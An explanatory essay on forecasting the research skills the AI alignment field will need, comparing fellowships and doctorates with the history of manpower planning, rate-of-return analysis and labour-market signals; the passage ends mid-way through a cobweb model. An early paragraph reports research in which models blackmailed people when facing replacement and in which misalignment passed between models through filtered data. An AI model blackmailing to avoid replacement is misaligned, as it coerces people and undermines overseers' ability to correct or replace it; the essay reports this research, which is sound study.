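# Can the alignment field forecast which research skills it will need?

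## How alignment researchers are trained, and why forecasts matter

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It is part of AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse of AI, the security of AI systems and government regulation of AI. Most of the courses and fellowships that prepare people for alignment research use the broader term "AI safety". The supply of researchers depends on choices made months or years ahead about which courses to run, which applicants to admit and which doctorates to start. The people making these choices have to guess which skills the field will need by the time the training ends.

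*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, places the work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models, while theoretical researchers reason, mostly with mathematics, about how future systems might behave and what properties would make them safe. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for newcomers, gives its writer's estimate that more than 80% of full-time researchers do empirical work.

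Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs a fellowship for outside researchers, and two of its projects illustrate empirical alignment research. In one, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information on their own. Models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. In the other, fellows trained a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that had a preference for owls, and the student acquired the preference. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both models came from the same base model. The projects drew on rather different abilities, since the first required building convincing fake companies and running the test many times, while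 the second required suspecting that traits could pass through unrelated data at all.

### Who does the work

AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Non-profits do much of the remaining work. Redwood Research, for instance, studies how to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned, and METR measures what new models can do. Universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and MIT have research groups, and governments have bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI. The field is larger now, as Anthropic's fellowship alone has taken more than 200 people since early 2025.

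The problems that alignment researchers should work on change quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out priorities agreed among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition had three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also stresses tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check oversight that companies have handed to other AI systems.

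The two meetings behind those editions were thirteen months apart. New priorities do not necessarily require new skills, and a person who built model tests in 2025 can probably build harder ones in 2026. But some of the newer items require quite different expertise. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, a measure on the 2026 list, takes knowledge that a machine learning engineer is unlikely to have.

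### Routes in, and how long each takes

People enter alignment research through short courses, fellowships, doctorates or direct hiring. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term placement in which a newcomer does research under a mentor, though some part-time online programs called fellowships are unpaid. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory current to November 2026, gives the lengths of many programs. For doctorates, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics gives an official US figure in *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*.

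| Route | Typical length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course (BlueDot) | 5 to 6 days | *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* |
| Engineering bootcamp (ARENA) | 4 to 5 weeks | Larkin |
| Full-time fellowship (ERA, MATS, LASR Labs) | 10 to 13 weeks | Larkin |
| Longer fellowship (Anthropic, Astra) | 4 to 5 months | Anthropic; Larkin |
| Extended placement (MATS extension, MATS Residency) | 6 to 24 months | Larkin |
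| US doctorate in computer and information sciences | median 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |
| Direct hiring | no fixed length | 80,000 Hours |

The short courses give students an overview and some contacts. ARENA is more practical, with programming exercises on deep learning, the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Many fellowship mentors assume that applicants already know this material. Fellowships consist mostly of a research project. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four write a technical paper under an experienced researcher. OpenAI (2026) scheduled its first Safety Fellowship for nearly five months, from September 2026 to February 2027, and expects fellows to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end.

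80,000 Hours distinguishes research contributors, who carry out projects, from research leads, who propose them, manage a team and set direction. In its view, the main benefit of a doctorate is practice at choosing and pursuing a research agenda, meaning a connected set of questions and methods, and the vast majority of leads have a doctorate. The median time to a doctorate is 5.7 years, or 7.0 years counted from the start of graduate school. These figures cover computing as a whole, so alignment students may be faster or slower. Many applicants first spend a year or two as research assistants to get the publications and references that strong programs ask for.

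Candidates hired directly have usually trained elsewhere, so this route looks the quickest because the employer adds no training period. 80,000 Hours reports two rough tests for engineers. Google DeepMind would probably interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major software library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both tests predate the AI agents that now write whole features at some companies, so they are a better guide to what employers expected then than to what they expect now.

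The most important number for planning is the training lead time, which runs from the decision to train someone to the day that person can do the work. It is longer than the training program itself. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applications for the winter 2027 program opened on 18 August 2026, and the program runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. A 12-week fellowship therefore takes nearly eight months from the opening of applications to the end of the program. About 80% of fellows who apply for the extension go on to it, which adds another 6 to 12 months and brings their total to roughly 14 to 20 months. These totals leave out the time the organisers spent choosing mentors and topics before applications opened.

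It also leaves out applicants' earlier work. According to the *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, the median person who gets into a selective full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading conference or the equivalent, and the median move into the field takes a year or more. The first claim is based on anecdote. Still, a newcomer with no research record should probably expect the move to take years.

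### MATS and its three types of researcher

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is the largest of the technical fellowships. It is an independent non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, and has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Each fellow joins a "stream", a group working on a shared agenda under one or more mentors, and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists streams ranging from building realistic cybersecurity benchmarks to the non-profit Alignment Research Center's mathematical program for explaining how neural networks produce their behavior. In autumn 2026 MATS added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations, as part of a move to three cohorts a year that lets it revise its mix of topics about every four months.

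Since 2024 MATS has described the people whom alignment teams hire as three types:

- An Iterator runs experiments quickly on an existing agenda, for example by repeating the simulated-company test under different instructions to find out which ones lead to blackmail.
- A Connector originates research directions, for example by working out why a trait might pass between models through unrelated data and designing the first experiment to check.
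- An Amplifier manages or communicates so that other people get more done, as MATS's own research managers do when they meet fellows and mentors each week to clear obstacles.

The types describe where a person is strongest, and one person can fit two of them. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, matters across the types. A Connector can contribute little without it, and it distinguishes a good Iterator from one who is only fast.

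### What a forecast would have to answer

Claims about what the field "needs" tend to combine four questions: how many people, with which skills, at what level of seniority, and by when. 80,000 Hours reports a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers, but warns on the same page that jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers. Both can be true if the scarce people are those senior enough to supervise. In that case, a program that considered only the first claim and doubled its intake of beginners would leave more people waiting for supervision. A forecast could also predict the field's size exactly but miss a change in the skills it needs, such as half the jobs moving from interpretability to testing agents.

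Suppose a program makes its decision at time *t*, training takes *L*, and the trainee should then get *W* years of use out of what they learned. The forecast has to hold from *t* + *L* to *t* + *L* + *W*. Its forecast horizon, which is how far ahead it looks, must therefore be at least *L*, and longer if the skills are to last. For someone who applied to MATS in August 2026 and skips the extension, *L* is about eight months. For someone who began a doctorate in September 2026 and takes the median time, *L* is 5.7 years, so they start work in the middle of 2032, when a forecast good enough for the fellowship may be useless.

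All four questions also depend on what "need" means. It can mean the jobs that employers will fund, or the work that would reduce risk most, whether or not anyone will pay for it. Forecasters can later check their predictions about funded jobs by counting vacancies and hires. They have no such test for judgements about which work would reduce risk most, and 80,000 Hours notes that people in the field disagree strongly about which approaches will work at all.

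The skills employers hire for can differ from the skills that would reduce risk. Theoretical research has few openings for contributors, which reflects what employers fund but doesn't show whether more theory would help. MATS observes that technical employers currently prefer Iterators, while people who set new agendas might be worth more to the field. Casper and Mindermann argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers lack the incentives to adopt them. If they are right, people who can write standards and get companies to follow them would also help reduce risk, but a forecast of research vacancies would not include those roles.

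Who runs a program affects which meaning it serves. In Anthropic's fellowship, the company's own researchers pitch the projects, and more than 35% of past fellows have joined the company full-time. Its organizers can plan around one employer's hiring, while the organizers of a program that supplies the whole field have to decide whose demand to plan for.

### Manpower forecasting and the three positions

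Governments have faced a version of this problem with engineers, teachers and doctors, and many turned to manpower forecasting, which estimates how many workers with each kind of skill or education a country will need at a future date. One method, the manpower requirements approach, works back from an output target through fixed ratios. For example, a hypothetical country wants to raise electricity output from 100 units to 150 in ten years. If it employs 20 workers per unit, and one worker in ten is an engineer, it will need 3,000 workers, including 300 engineers. If 150 of today's 200 engineers will still be at work, it has to train 150 more. The forecast's accuracy depends on the ratios staying the same, but employers may hire technicians instead when engineers become expensive. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with another as relative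 wages change, and fixed ratios in effect set it to zero. A common score for such forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the errors as a percentage, ignoring their direction. A forecast 20% too high and another 20% too low therefore average to an error of 20%. Alignment research would pose an extra difficulty at the first step, setting an output target, because it has no agreed unit of output.

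Someone who plans training for alignment researchers can take one of three positions.

- Forecast needs and train to meet them. Programs would estimate which skills the field will want when the training ends, and at what seniority, and set their places and teaching to match.
- Follow present demand. Programs would watch labour-market signals, which are present evidence of demand such as wages, vacancies, job advertisements and graduates' employment, and adjust each new intake accordingly.
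- Train people who can change direction. Programs would concentrate on flexible skills, meaning abilities that keep their value when tasks, tools or research topics change, and would expect researchers to pick up the specialised ones as the need arises.

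## The case for forecasting needs and training to meet them

The Mediterranean Regional Project, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched in 1961, was one of the first attempts to plan education from a forecast of jobs. It covered Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia. Forecasting the alignment field's needs and training people to meet them would require a similar method.

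### The Mediterranean Regional Project

*A OCDE e a mudança de paradigma nas políticas públicas de educação* (Lemos, 2014) traces the project to a request from Portugal. In 1958–59 almost every nine-year-old there was at school, but only 24% of thirteen-year-olds were. The education minister, Francisco Leite Pinto, wanted to spend far more than the Salazar dictatorship would allow, so he proposed a joint study with the OECD's predecessor. Portuguese specialists would do the work and foreign experts would advise, which the regime found easier to accept. The OECD then extended the study to five other countries with low incomes, large farming populations and too few qualified workers. In each country a team of five or six, including economists, statisticians and education specialists, estimated educational needs for 1961 to 1975 and the cost of meeting them.

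At the time, many people thought the mix of graduates should roughly match the mix of jobs. Planners looked 10 to 20 years ahead because it could take that long to educate the people a country needed to meet its targets (Hughes, 1993, *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries*).

The teams also had to produce a plan that a finance ministry could use. According to Willems (1996), in *Manpower forecasting and modelling replacement demand*, once a team had estimated the number of graduates at each level, it had to work out how many teachers and schools and how much equipment they would need, what the expansion would cost, and how to spread that cost over annual budgets. Lyons (1966), in *The Oecd Mediterranean Regional Project*, went further and argued that schooling, adult education, job placement and careers information should all fit into a country's wider economic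 and social policy.

*International Organizations and Educational Change in Spain during the 1960s* (Delgado Gómez-Escalonilla, 2020) describes how Spain's planners expected industry to grow and farming to lose workers, so they called for more technicians, scientists and managers. They calculated that education spending had to rise from about 14 billion pesetas in 1962 (1.8% of national product) to 66 billion in 1975 (4%). Spain raised the school-leaving age to 14 and opened more technical schools, but the government never spent what the plan called for. Secondary enrolment had reached only 31% by the end of the decade, against a goal of 50% for 1975.

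### Requirements and market demand

Herbert Parnes, a labour economist at Ohio State University, set out the project's method in 1962. He adapted it from a method the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had developed in the 1950s, and his version became the standard form of the manpower requirements approach.

Parnes insisted that a manpower requirement is different from a forecast of market demand. A market forecast estimates how many engineers employers will hire. A requirement is the number of engineers the country needs at work to reach a chosen target, whether or not employers would hire that many on their own. In a passage that both Willems and Hughes quote, Parnes called the concept "more a technological than an economic one".

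Parnes argued that output per worker rises mainly because production techniques change, and that the techniques determine which jobs people have to do. A farm that replaces horses with tractors needs someone who can repair tractors, even if mechanics are expensive. He accepted that employers can often produce the same output with different mixes of workers. He claimed only that, within limits, a given level of productivity determines the mix of workers by broad category.

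Hughes describes a related distinction that American forecasters drew in the early 1960s. An "onlooker forecast" estimates how much the economy will produce with a given supply of labour. A "policy conditional forecast" estimates the workers needed to produce a target output. If the country will not have enough of them, the government should act. Parnes's requirements are policy conditional forecasts, so a planner who finds that a country will be short of engineers is saying that it must train more engineers or accept less growth, not predicting that the shortage will happen.

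This makes a requirement hard to test. If employers hire fewer engineers than the plan specified, the planner can reply that the country missed its target, or that there were too few engineers to hire. The clearest evidence against a requirement would be a country that reached its target without the workers. Spain is a difficult case for Parnes, because its economy grew by around 7% a year through the 1960s while its training fell well behind the plan. Delgado Gómez-Escalonilla explains that Spanish firms relied on technology imported through foreign investment and transfer contracts. A planner could answer that Spain still needed the extra technicians if it wanted to develop its own technology. If so, the requirement depended on a choice about where to get technology as well as on a growth target.

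### Parnes's eight steps

Parnes seldom wrote his method as mathematics, but Willems supplies formulas for most of it. In words, the steps are:

1. Count the people at work in the base year by industry, occupation and education.
2. Forecast the whole labour force in the target year. For each age group and sex, labour force = population × share who work or look for work. The total is a ceiling on what the plan can ask for.
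3. Forecast employment in each industry: workers = target output ÷ output per worker.
4. Divide each industry's workers among occupations: workers in an occupation = industry's workers × the occupation's share of them. Then add up the results across industries.
5. Convert occupations into education: people who need a qualification = workers in the occupation × the share of them who need it. Then add up across occupations.
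6. Estimate the future supply of people with each qualification. The surviving stock = present stock × (1 − yearly loss rate)^years, and the planner adds the graduates expected from existing courses.
7. Subtract supply from requirement to find how far the number of graduates has to change.
8. Work out how many students must enrol, and when, to produce those graduates.

The shares in steps 4 and 5 largely determine the result. For occupations, planners could extend past trends or copy the mix in richer countries and more modern firms, on the theory that their own industries were heading the same way. For a few occupations, such as teaching and medicine, they could apply a set ratio. For education, Parnes recommended using the qualifications that people in each occupation already had. He admitted that this assumes the present arrangement is the best one, which it usually isn't.

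Step 6 also involves some guesswork. With good census data, planners can follow each age group over time and see how many people leave work. For planners without such data, Parnes suggested assuming a loss of about 2.5% a year from deaths and retirements, but warned that growing professions lose a smaller share. He advised planners to estimate supply by qualification rather than occupation, because they could rarely predict how many trained people would move into other jobs.

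Expanding training also increases the demand for trained people, because somebody has to teach the extra students. In a planning model that the economists Jan Tinbergen and Hendricus Bos built in 1965, everyone with higher education works either in production or as a teacher. If each teacher has 25 students, a country that adds 1,000 students needs 40 more graduates to teach instead of working in production, before any of the new students finish.

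### A worked example

Suppose a country wants an industry's annual output to reach 12 billion, in its own currency, ten years from now. The planners expect each worker to produce 40,000 a year, so the industry will need 300,000 workers. If 4% of them are engineers, it will need 12,000 engineers, and if 75% of those need a degree, it will need 9,000 graduates.

The industry has 7,000 such graduates today. If it loses 3% of them each year, about 5,160 will remain after ten years. The country therefore has to train about 3,840 more. This estimate ignores the few new graduates who will also leave.

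Now suppose that each worker will produce 50,000. The industry then needs only 240,000 workers, and the number of graduates to train falls to about 2,040. The 25% rise in productivity cuts the training need by almost half because the surviving stock stays the same and the whole reduction falls on new graduates.

The difference grows again at step 8. Suppose universities now produce 250 of these graduates a year from a five-year course, and the first class planners can enlarge starts next year. The 1,250 people who will graduate over the next five years are already students. In the first case, universities have to supply the other 2,590 in the five years after that, or nearly 520 a year, so planners would more than double the course. In the second case, universities need to supply only about 160 a year, so planners would cut the course by more than a third.

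The planners can partly answer this with Parnes's own argument. If techniques determine who does the work, an industry that produces more per worker probably uses more machinery and employs a larger share of engineers. If that share rises from 4% to 5%, the industry again needs 12,000 engineers, and the training need returns to 3,840.

| | Base case | Higher productivity | Higher productivity, more engineers |
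|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Workers | 300,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Engineers | 12,000 (4%) | 9,600 (4%) | 12,000 (5%) |
| Graduates required | 9,000 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Surviving stock | 5,160 | 5,160 | 5,160 |
| Graduates to train | 3,840 | 2,040 | 3,840 |

I chose 5% so that the two changes cancel exactly, and a real industry would not be so tidy.

The planners would still need evidence of how the share of engineers changes as productivity rises. Copying the share from richer countries is risky, because a 1970 OECD study that Hughes cites found very different mixes of skills in countries at the same level of development.

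Planners kept using the fixed-ratio model even though many economists severely criticised it for ignoring how employers respond to wages. The labour economist Richard Freeman called it one of the most widely used tools for studying labour skills.

### Why planners might not wait for wages to rise

The best defence of forecasting is that some skills take so long to teach that training has to start before the need is obvious. In 1991 the economist George Psacharopoulos argued that governments should stop forecasting manpower and study how their labour markets were behaving. Claudio de Moura Castro, a specialist in training, agreed with him about most trades. Plumbers and welders train quickly, so nobody has to guess how many a country will want in ten years. But a nuclear engineer takes ten years to train, and somebody first has to create the courses. If a country waited for nuclear engineers'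 salaries to shoot up before it started, its first new engineers would be ready more than ten years later.

Waiting for salaries to signal a shortage does more harm the longer it takes to set up and complete training. Suppose engineers' salaries jump this year and a new course takes two years to set up. The first engineers would arrive in year twelve, and the country would be short of them until then unless it could hire abroad. A shortage of welders could end within a year if a six-month course already exists.

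Castro's *Training* describes a case in which planners could foresee demand. When Brazil decided to build a large steelworks in the Paraíba valley, it needed thousands of skilled workers on a tight timetable. The region had only cattle and coffee plantations, so recruits had no experienced steelworkers to learn from. Planners in that position can estimate the jobs from the plant's design, long before any vacancies appear. This is about as close as a real case comes to Parnes's technological requirement.

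Training people in a skill can also help create demand for that skill. Singapore's technical schools trained people slightly beyond what local industry needed, to encourage firms to adopt newer technology. Norway's oil company sent engineers to Britain to learn offshore drilling, and they started the company's own offshore work when they returned. A planner who looked only at existing drilling jobs in Norway would have seen no reason to send them.

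Castro still thought that demand should guide most training, and he complained about vocational schools whose graduates could not find work. His argument shows only that some training has to start early. It doesn't make the forecast more accurate, and a country that trains nuclear engineers for reactors it never builds has wasted ten years of their time. The case for forecasting is strongest when training is slow and somebody has already committed to the project that will employ the trainees, as Brazil had with its steelworks.

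### The steps applied to alignment research

The mix of roles is the easiest input to start with for alignment, because people in the field have suggested numbers. In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people, including researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the people the field needed. Its staff later said many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. They also estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators.

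Suppose a group of employers wants to add 200 Iterators within two years. By the interviewees' ratio, they would also need 40 Amplifiers and 4 to 8 Connectors. But if each Amplifier can manage ten Iterators, 20 would be enough, so the estimate for Amplifiers varies by a factor of two.

The employers would not need to train all those managers from scratch, since many organisations promote from within. If they promoted Iterators into half of the posts, they would need only 10 to 20 managers from elsewhere, but they would then have to replace those 10 to 20 Iterators. They would also have to replace people who leave. With 400 staff, they would lose about 24 people over two years if 3% left each year, and about 111, more than half the planned expansion, if 15% did.

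| Input | What it means in alignment research | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Funded posts, completed tests of models, or reduced risk | Employers can count posts and tests; nobody has an agreed unit for reduced risk |
| Output per worker | Tests or projects per researcher each year | An employer can measure its own past rate; the future rate is a guess |
| Mix of roles | About 50 Iterators to 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors | Opinions from 2024 |
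| Present stock | Researchers of each type now at work | Employers know their own staff; totals for the field are estimates |
| Losses | Mostly moves to other jobs, in a field this young | A guess |
| Training time | From about 10 weeks for a fellowship to a median of 5.7 years for a doctorate | Well known for the programs, less so for the earlier preparation |

Parnes's shares describe everyone who works in an industry, while the MATS ratio describes the people employers wanted to hire next. If teams were short of managers in 2024, they would have asked for a higher proportion of managers than they needed in the long run. A program that kept using the ratio after teams filled the gap would train too many managers.

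### What could stand in for output

Parnes saw that his method does not suit some targets. If a country wants 50% more hydroelectric capacity, he wrote in 1967, planners can be reasonably confident about how many more engineers it needs. But in a passage that Alacevich quotes in *Development and education*, he doubted that anyone could "reasonably talk about raising the level of citizenship by 50 per cent". Even if they could, he did not see how they would work out how much more education that required.

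Some alignment work resembles the hydroelectric case. A company that plans to release 12 models a year and run 25 safety tests on each will need to complete 300 tests a year. If one person can complete six a year, the company needs 50 people. If AI agents help each person complete 12, it needs 25. The forecast's accuracy depends on the productivity estimate, but the company can check that estimate against its own records.

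Other alignment work is more like citizenship. The fellows who found that a model could pass on a preference through unrelated number sequences were not meeting a planned need for that discovery. No planner could have said how many Connectors it would take to make a second one, or how much safer it would make anyone. Much of the work that might reduce risk most is probably like this.

In practice, a planner can start from the available budget instead. If funders have set aside $60 million a year and each post costs $300,000, they can pay for 200 posts, and the planner can then work out the mix of roles. A fellowship could do this today by asking employers and funders about their budgets, but it would then be forecasting market demand, which Parnes distinguished from a requirement.

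Another advantage for governments in the Mediterranean project was that they could both set the growth target and pay for the schools. No single body does both for alignment research, though a large AI company that runs its own fellowship comes close.

The alignment field has its own version of the teacher problem. Suppose programs train the 200 new Iterators in four groups of 50, with each group split into teams of four like those at LASR Labs. Each group would need about 13 experienced researchers as supervisors. These are often the people employers most want to do research or manage staff, so a forecast that ignored the need for supervisors would overstate how fast the field could grow.

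### Which alignment roles are like nuclear engineers

Moura Castro's argument applies much better to some alignment roles than to others. MATS judged in 2024 that recruits from other fields could need six months or more of extra training to work as Iterators. Organisations often hired Amplifiers who had little background in AI safety, since other industries already train plenty of managers. If either group runs short, programs can probably watch what employers ask for and respond within a year or two.

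Connectors take much longer to develop. They learn through wide reading and long arguments with other researchers, and MATS found no quick way to train them or even identify them early. Research leads are also slow to train if they take the usual route through a doctorate. A program that waited for vacancies before developing these people would make the mistake that Moura Castro described.

Yet the available numbers are least useful for Connectors. The people MATS interviewed were mostly describing hires for research already under way, but small organisations often form around one Connector's idea, so a founder may create a job that no existing employer would have listed. The numbers are also so small that, in the example above, the forecast would double from four to eight if one interviewee asked for two Connectors instead of one.

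## The case for following present demand instead

Economists attacked the manpower requirements approach almost as soon as planners adopted it. In 1967 the economist Robinson Hollister raised basic doubts about the method in an evaluation published by the OECD, and Mark Blaug compared it with other ways of planning education. In *The practice of manpower forecasting*, Ahamad and Blaug (1973) examined ten forecasting studies from eight countries, including Britain, India and Nigeria. By 1991 Psacharopoulos thought planning was "becoming a word to avoid". The critics wanted governments to stop estimating jobs ten years ahead and to watch what employers were paying for now.

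### Employers can change the ratios

The fixed ratios in the requirements approach set the elasticity of substitution between workers to zero. For two kinds of worker, with numbers *L*₁ and *L*₂ and wages *W*₁ and *W*₂, the formula is:

elasticity = − change in log(*L*₁ ÷ *L*₂) ÷ change in log(*W*₁ ÷ *W*₂)

A small change in a logarithm is approximately a percentage change. With an elasticity of 1, if engineers' pay rises 1% relative to technicians' pay, employers use about 1% fewer engineers per technician. With an elasticity of zero, they keep the same mix whatever the relative pay.

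The industry in the earlier worked example needed 12,000 engineers, 9,000 of them graduates, and therefore had to train 3,840 people. Suppose it also employs 24,000 technicians, and engineers' pay then rises by 20% relative to technicians' pay. If the two groups together stay at 36,000 people, the training need depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Engineers per technician | Engineers | Graduates to train |
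|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 12,000 | 3,840 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 10,590 | 2,780 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 9,280 | 1,800 |

An elasticity of 2 cuts the number to train by more than half, although output and productivity are the same in every row.

Forecasters can repair some of this. Willems notes that Freeman, and later the Dutch economists Borghans and Heijke, showed how to build substitution into a requirements model. But the planner must then forecast future wages too. In a 1981 study of Indonesia's energy sector, Psacharopoulos himself acknowledged that the old method had an advantage in narrow technical specialties where other workers cannot easily fill in. He added that a country cannot reserve its new accountants for the energy sector, because they may take jobs elsewhere.

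### Jobs, qualifications and what employers do with graduates

Parnes's method also has to turn jobs into qualifications, and Willems considers this the weakest step in the early models. People reach most jobs by several routes. Hollister separated three causes of change in a country's educational requirements: growth of the whole workforce, a shift towards occupations that call for more education, and a rise in the education of people within the same occupation. Hollister found that the rise within occupations mattered most, though planners had built their method around the shift between occupations.

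Suppose, for example, that a country has 1,000 technicians, 20% of them with degrees, and ten years later has 1,200, 40% of them with degrees. The number of graduate technicians has risen by 280, from 200 to 480. Growth in the number of technicians accounts for only 40 of these, and the higher share with degrees accounts for the other 240. That share may have risen because the work became harder, or because universities turned out more graduates and employers hired them once they could get a graduate for much the same pay. Hollister's evidence fitted both explanations. In the second case, the country would appear to "need" however many graduates it had chosen to produce, and a planner who treated the 40% as a technical requirement would be projecting past enrolment policy into the future.

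Employers also rearrange work to suit the people available. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter from a workshop on the market for American scientists and engineers, companies with plenty of PhD engineers may move some into administration or sales, or give them less technical support. When PhD engineers are scarce, technicians take over some of their tasks. If employers can't rearrange the work quickly, they may accept weaker candidates, and the shortage then leads to errors and slower development rather than unfilled posts.

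Planners still produced very exact numbers. *Labour market signals & indicators* (Gray, Warrender and colleagues, 1996), a research paper for Britain's Overseas Development Administration, describes forecasts in Indonesia and the Philippines that gave the number of workers needed in an occupation in a single region to the nearest ten, or even the nearest one. Yet officials could not agree on who counted as a "technician" or a "skilled worker". The forecasts also did not cover what a plumber or an architect would have to know, which a college needs to decide before it can design a course. The alignment field could make the same mistake by forecasting that it needs 200 Iterators without finding out what they should be able to do.

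### The planning paradox

Ahamad and Blaug also pointed out that planners need long-range forecasts because education takes years to change, but forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend. Economists came to call this the paradox of manpower planning.

Much of the loss comes from small errors that compound. Suppose planners get every ratio right but expect output per worker to grow by 2% a year when it actually grows by 3%. After two years they have overestimated the number of workers needed by about 2%, which hardly matters. After ten years the overestimate is about 10%, and the industry in the worked example would have to train about 3,000 graduates instead of 3,840.

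Willems concludes that medium-term forecasts seem most suitable, which fits fellowships much better than doctorates. Castro's case for forecasting when training is slow, as it is for nuclear engineers, therefore applies to the occupations whose needs are hardest to forecast. His argument and the paradox are both correct, but neither makes the planner's forecasts more accurate.

More basically, Hollister questioned whether forecasts changed anything. If students choose their own courses, a plan to train more engineers may not change how many enrol, and nobody can know how many would have enrolled without it. From the 1980s, several governments dropped the targets and published forecasts covering only the next few years to inform students and careers advisers.

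### Rates of return to education

The critics first proposed to replace the forecast with a calculation about money. For each kind of education, an analyst compares the cost with the extra income that graduates earn, year by year, and discounts later income because people value it less than income today:

net present value = −cost + sum over each year *t* of [extra income in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*]

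The rate of return is the discount rate *r* at which a course's net present value is zero. Governments should expand courses with a high return and cut those with a low one. The private return counts the student's own costs and extra income after tax. The social return counts everyone's spending on the course and the extra income before tax.

Suppose a one-year course costs a student $40,000 in fees and lost earnings, and graduates earn $5,000 a year more after tax for 30 years. The private return is about 12%. If the government spends another $30,000 per student, and the extra income before tax is $7,000 a year, the social return is about 9%. A planner can compare these figures with the returns on other courses without estimating how many workers the country will need.

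However, the $5,000 advantage was measured among people who took the course years ago, when it may have been rarer or had a different syllabus. If the advantage for new graduates has shrunk to $2,500, the private return is below 5%, and this won't show up in earnings records for years. The same problem affects the case for primary schools in poor countries, since their high measured returns come from adults who went to school when far fewer children did. So the method still relies on a forecast, because it assumes that future graduates will earn what past graduates earned.

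Economists had other objections. Graduates may earn more because they were more able to begin with, and employers may be using the degree to pick them out. A trained worker may take a job that someone else would have had, so the country gains less than the worker does. A college also can't use the method to judge whether its present teaching is good. These disputes mattered because the World Bank moved away from vocational training partly on the basis of calculations that general schooling paid better. Vocational training's share of the Bank's education lending fell from about 30% in the 1970s to 5% by 1994.

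The standard rate-of-return calculation leaves out benefits to other people, which is its most important omission for alignment research. If a researcher finds a way to detect a deceptive model, almost all of the benefit goes to people who will never pay that researcher. A rate of return for an alignment fellowship would therefore mainly measure what employers pay its graduates.

### Watching the labour market

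After supporting manpower planning for three decades, the World Bank rejected the requirements approach in 1991 and recommended that governments monitor their labour markets instead. In *Manpower planning in a market economy with labor market signals*, Van Adams, Middleton and Ziderman (1992) proposed that planners become labour-market analysts who track changes in wages and employment and evaluate training programs.

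Gray and colleagues define a signal as a single piece of raw evidence, such as one job advertisement, and an indicator as several signals that together suggest a trend. An increase in advertisements for interpretability researchers might mean only that one company is expanding. If pay is also rising and recent fellows are finding such jobs faster, a shortage becomes more likely. The right evidence depends on the decision, and the World Bank team proposed different data for each:

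| Decision | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| Which training a person should take | Wage rises, vacancy rates, graduates' jobs, enrolments |
| How to run a training system | Costs of alternative courses, rates of return, employees' accounts of how they trained |
| How to make the labour market work better | Wage gaps unrelated to productivity, movement between jobs, laws that keep wages from changing |
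| How much public money to spend on training | Capacity of private training, balance of supply and demand, changes in the economy |

A college can track some of present demand with little effort by picking a few people who know local employers well and asking them the same questions at regular intervals. Folk (1966), in *Starting Salaries of Engineers and Scientists*, explains that starting salaries are particularly informative because new graduates can go anywhere and few employers have a protected pool of applicants. A company that wants more graduates has to offer higher pay.

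Wages can also help check claims of a shortage. After the Second World War, Americans worried that the country had too few engineers to keep its technological lead. Daniel Kuehn and Hal Salzman report that several economists looked for a shortage in wages, employment and graduate numbers and found little evidence of one. Similar scepticism is warranted when an employer complains about a lack of alignment researchers but has neither raised its pay offers nor left posts unfilled.

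Signals have weaknesses too. In Bombay, researchers found that wages depended mainly on the size of the firm and not on the worker's education, so a high wage there was weak evidence that a skill was scarce. Gray and colleagues also warn that the new method needs skilled analysts, and a shortage of them helped discredit the old one. A college that notices a change in demand may be unable to act on it if a ministry controls its courses. Wage data and vacancy counts are also hard to interpret without a theory of how they connect, and the best-known theory of this kind gives a reason not to follow wages too closely.

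### The cobweb

*A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) models a market in which supply lags behind demand because engineers take years to train. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the resulting cycle. Demand jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. No new engineers are ready, so wages rise sharply and employers complain of a shortage. The high wages attract students, who graduate together four years later, and wages drop. People then talk of a glut, enrolment falls, and four years later engineers are scarce again.

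The model needs two equations. Employers pay less when engineers are plentiful, and students respond to the wage they see when they enrol:

wage = 120 − supply

next supply = 0.8 × today's wage

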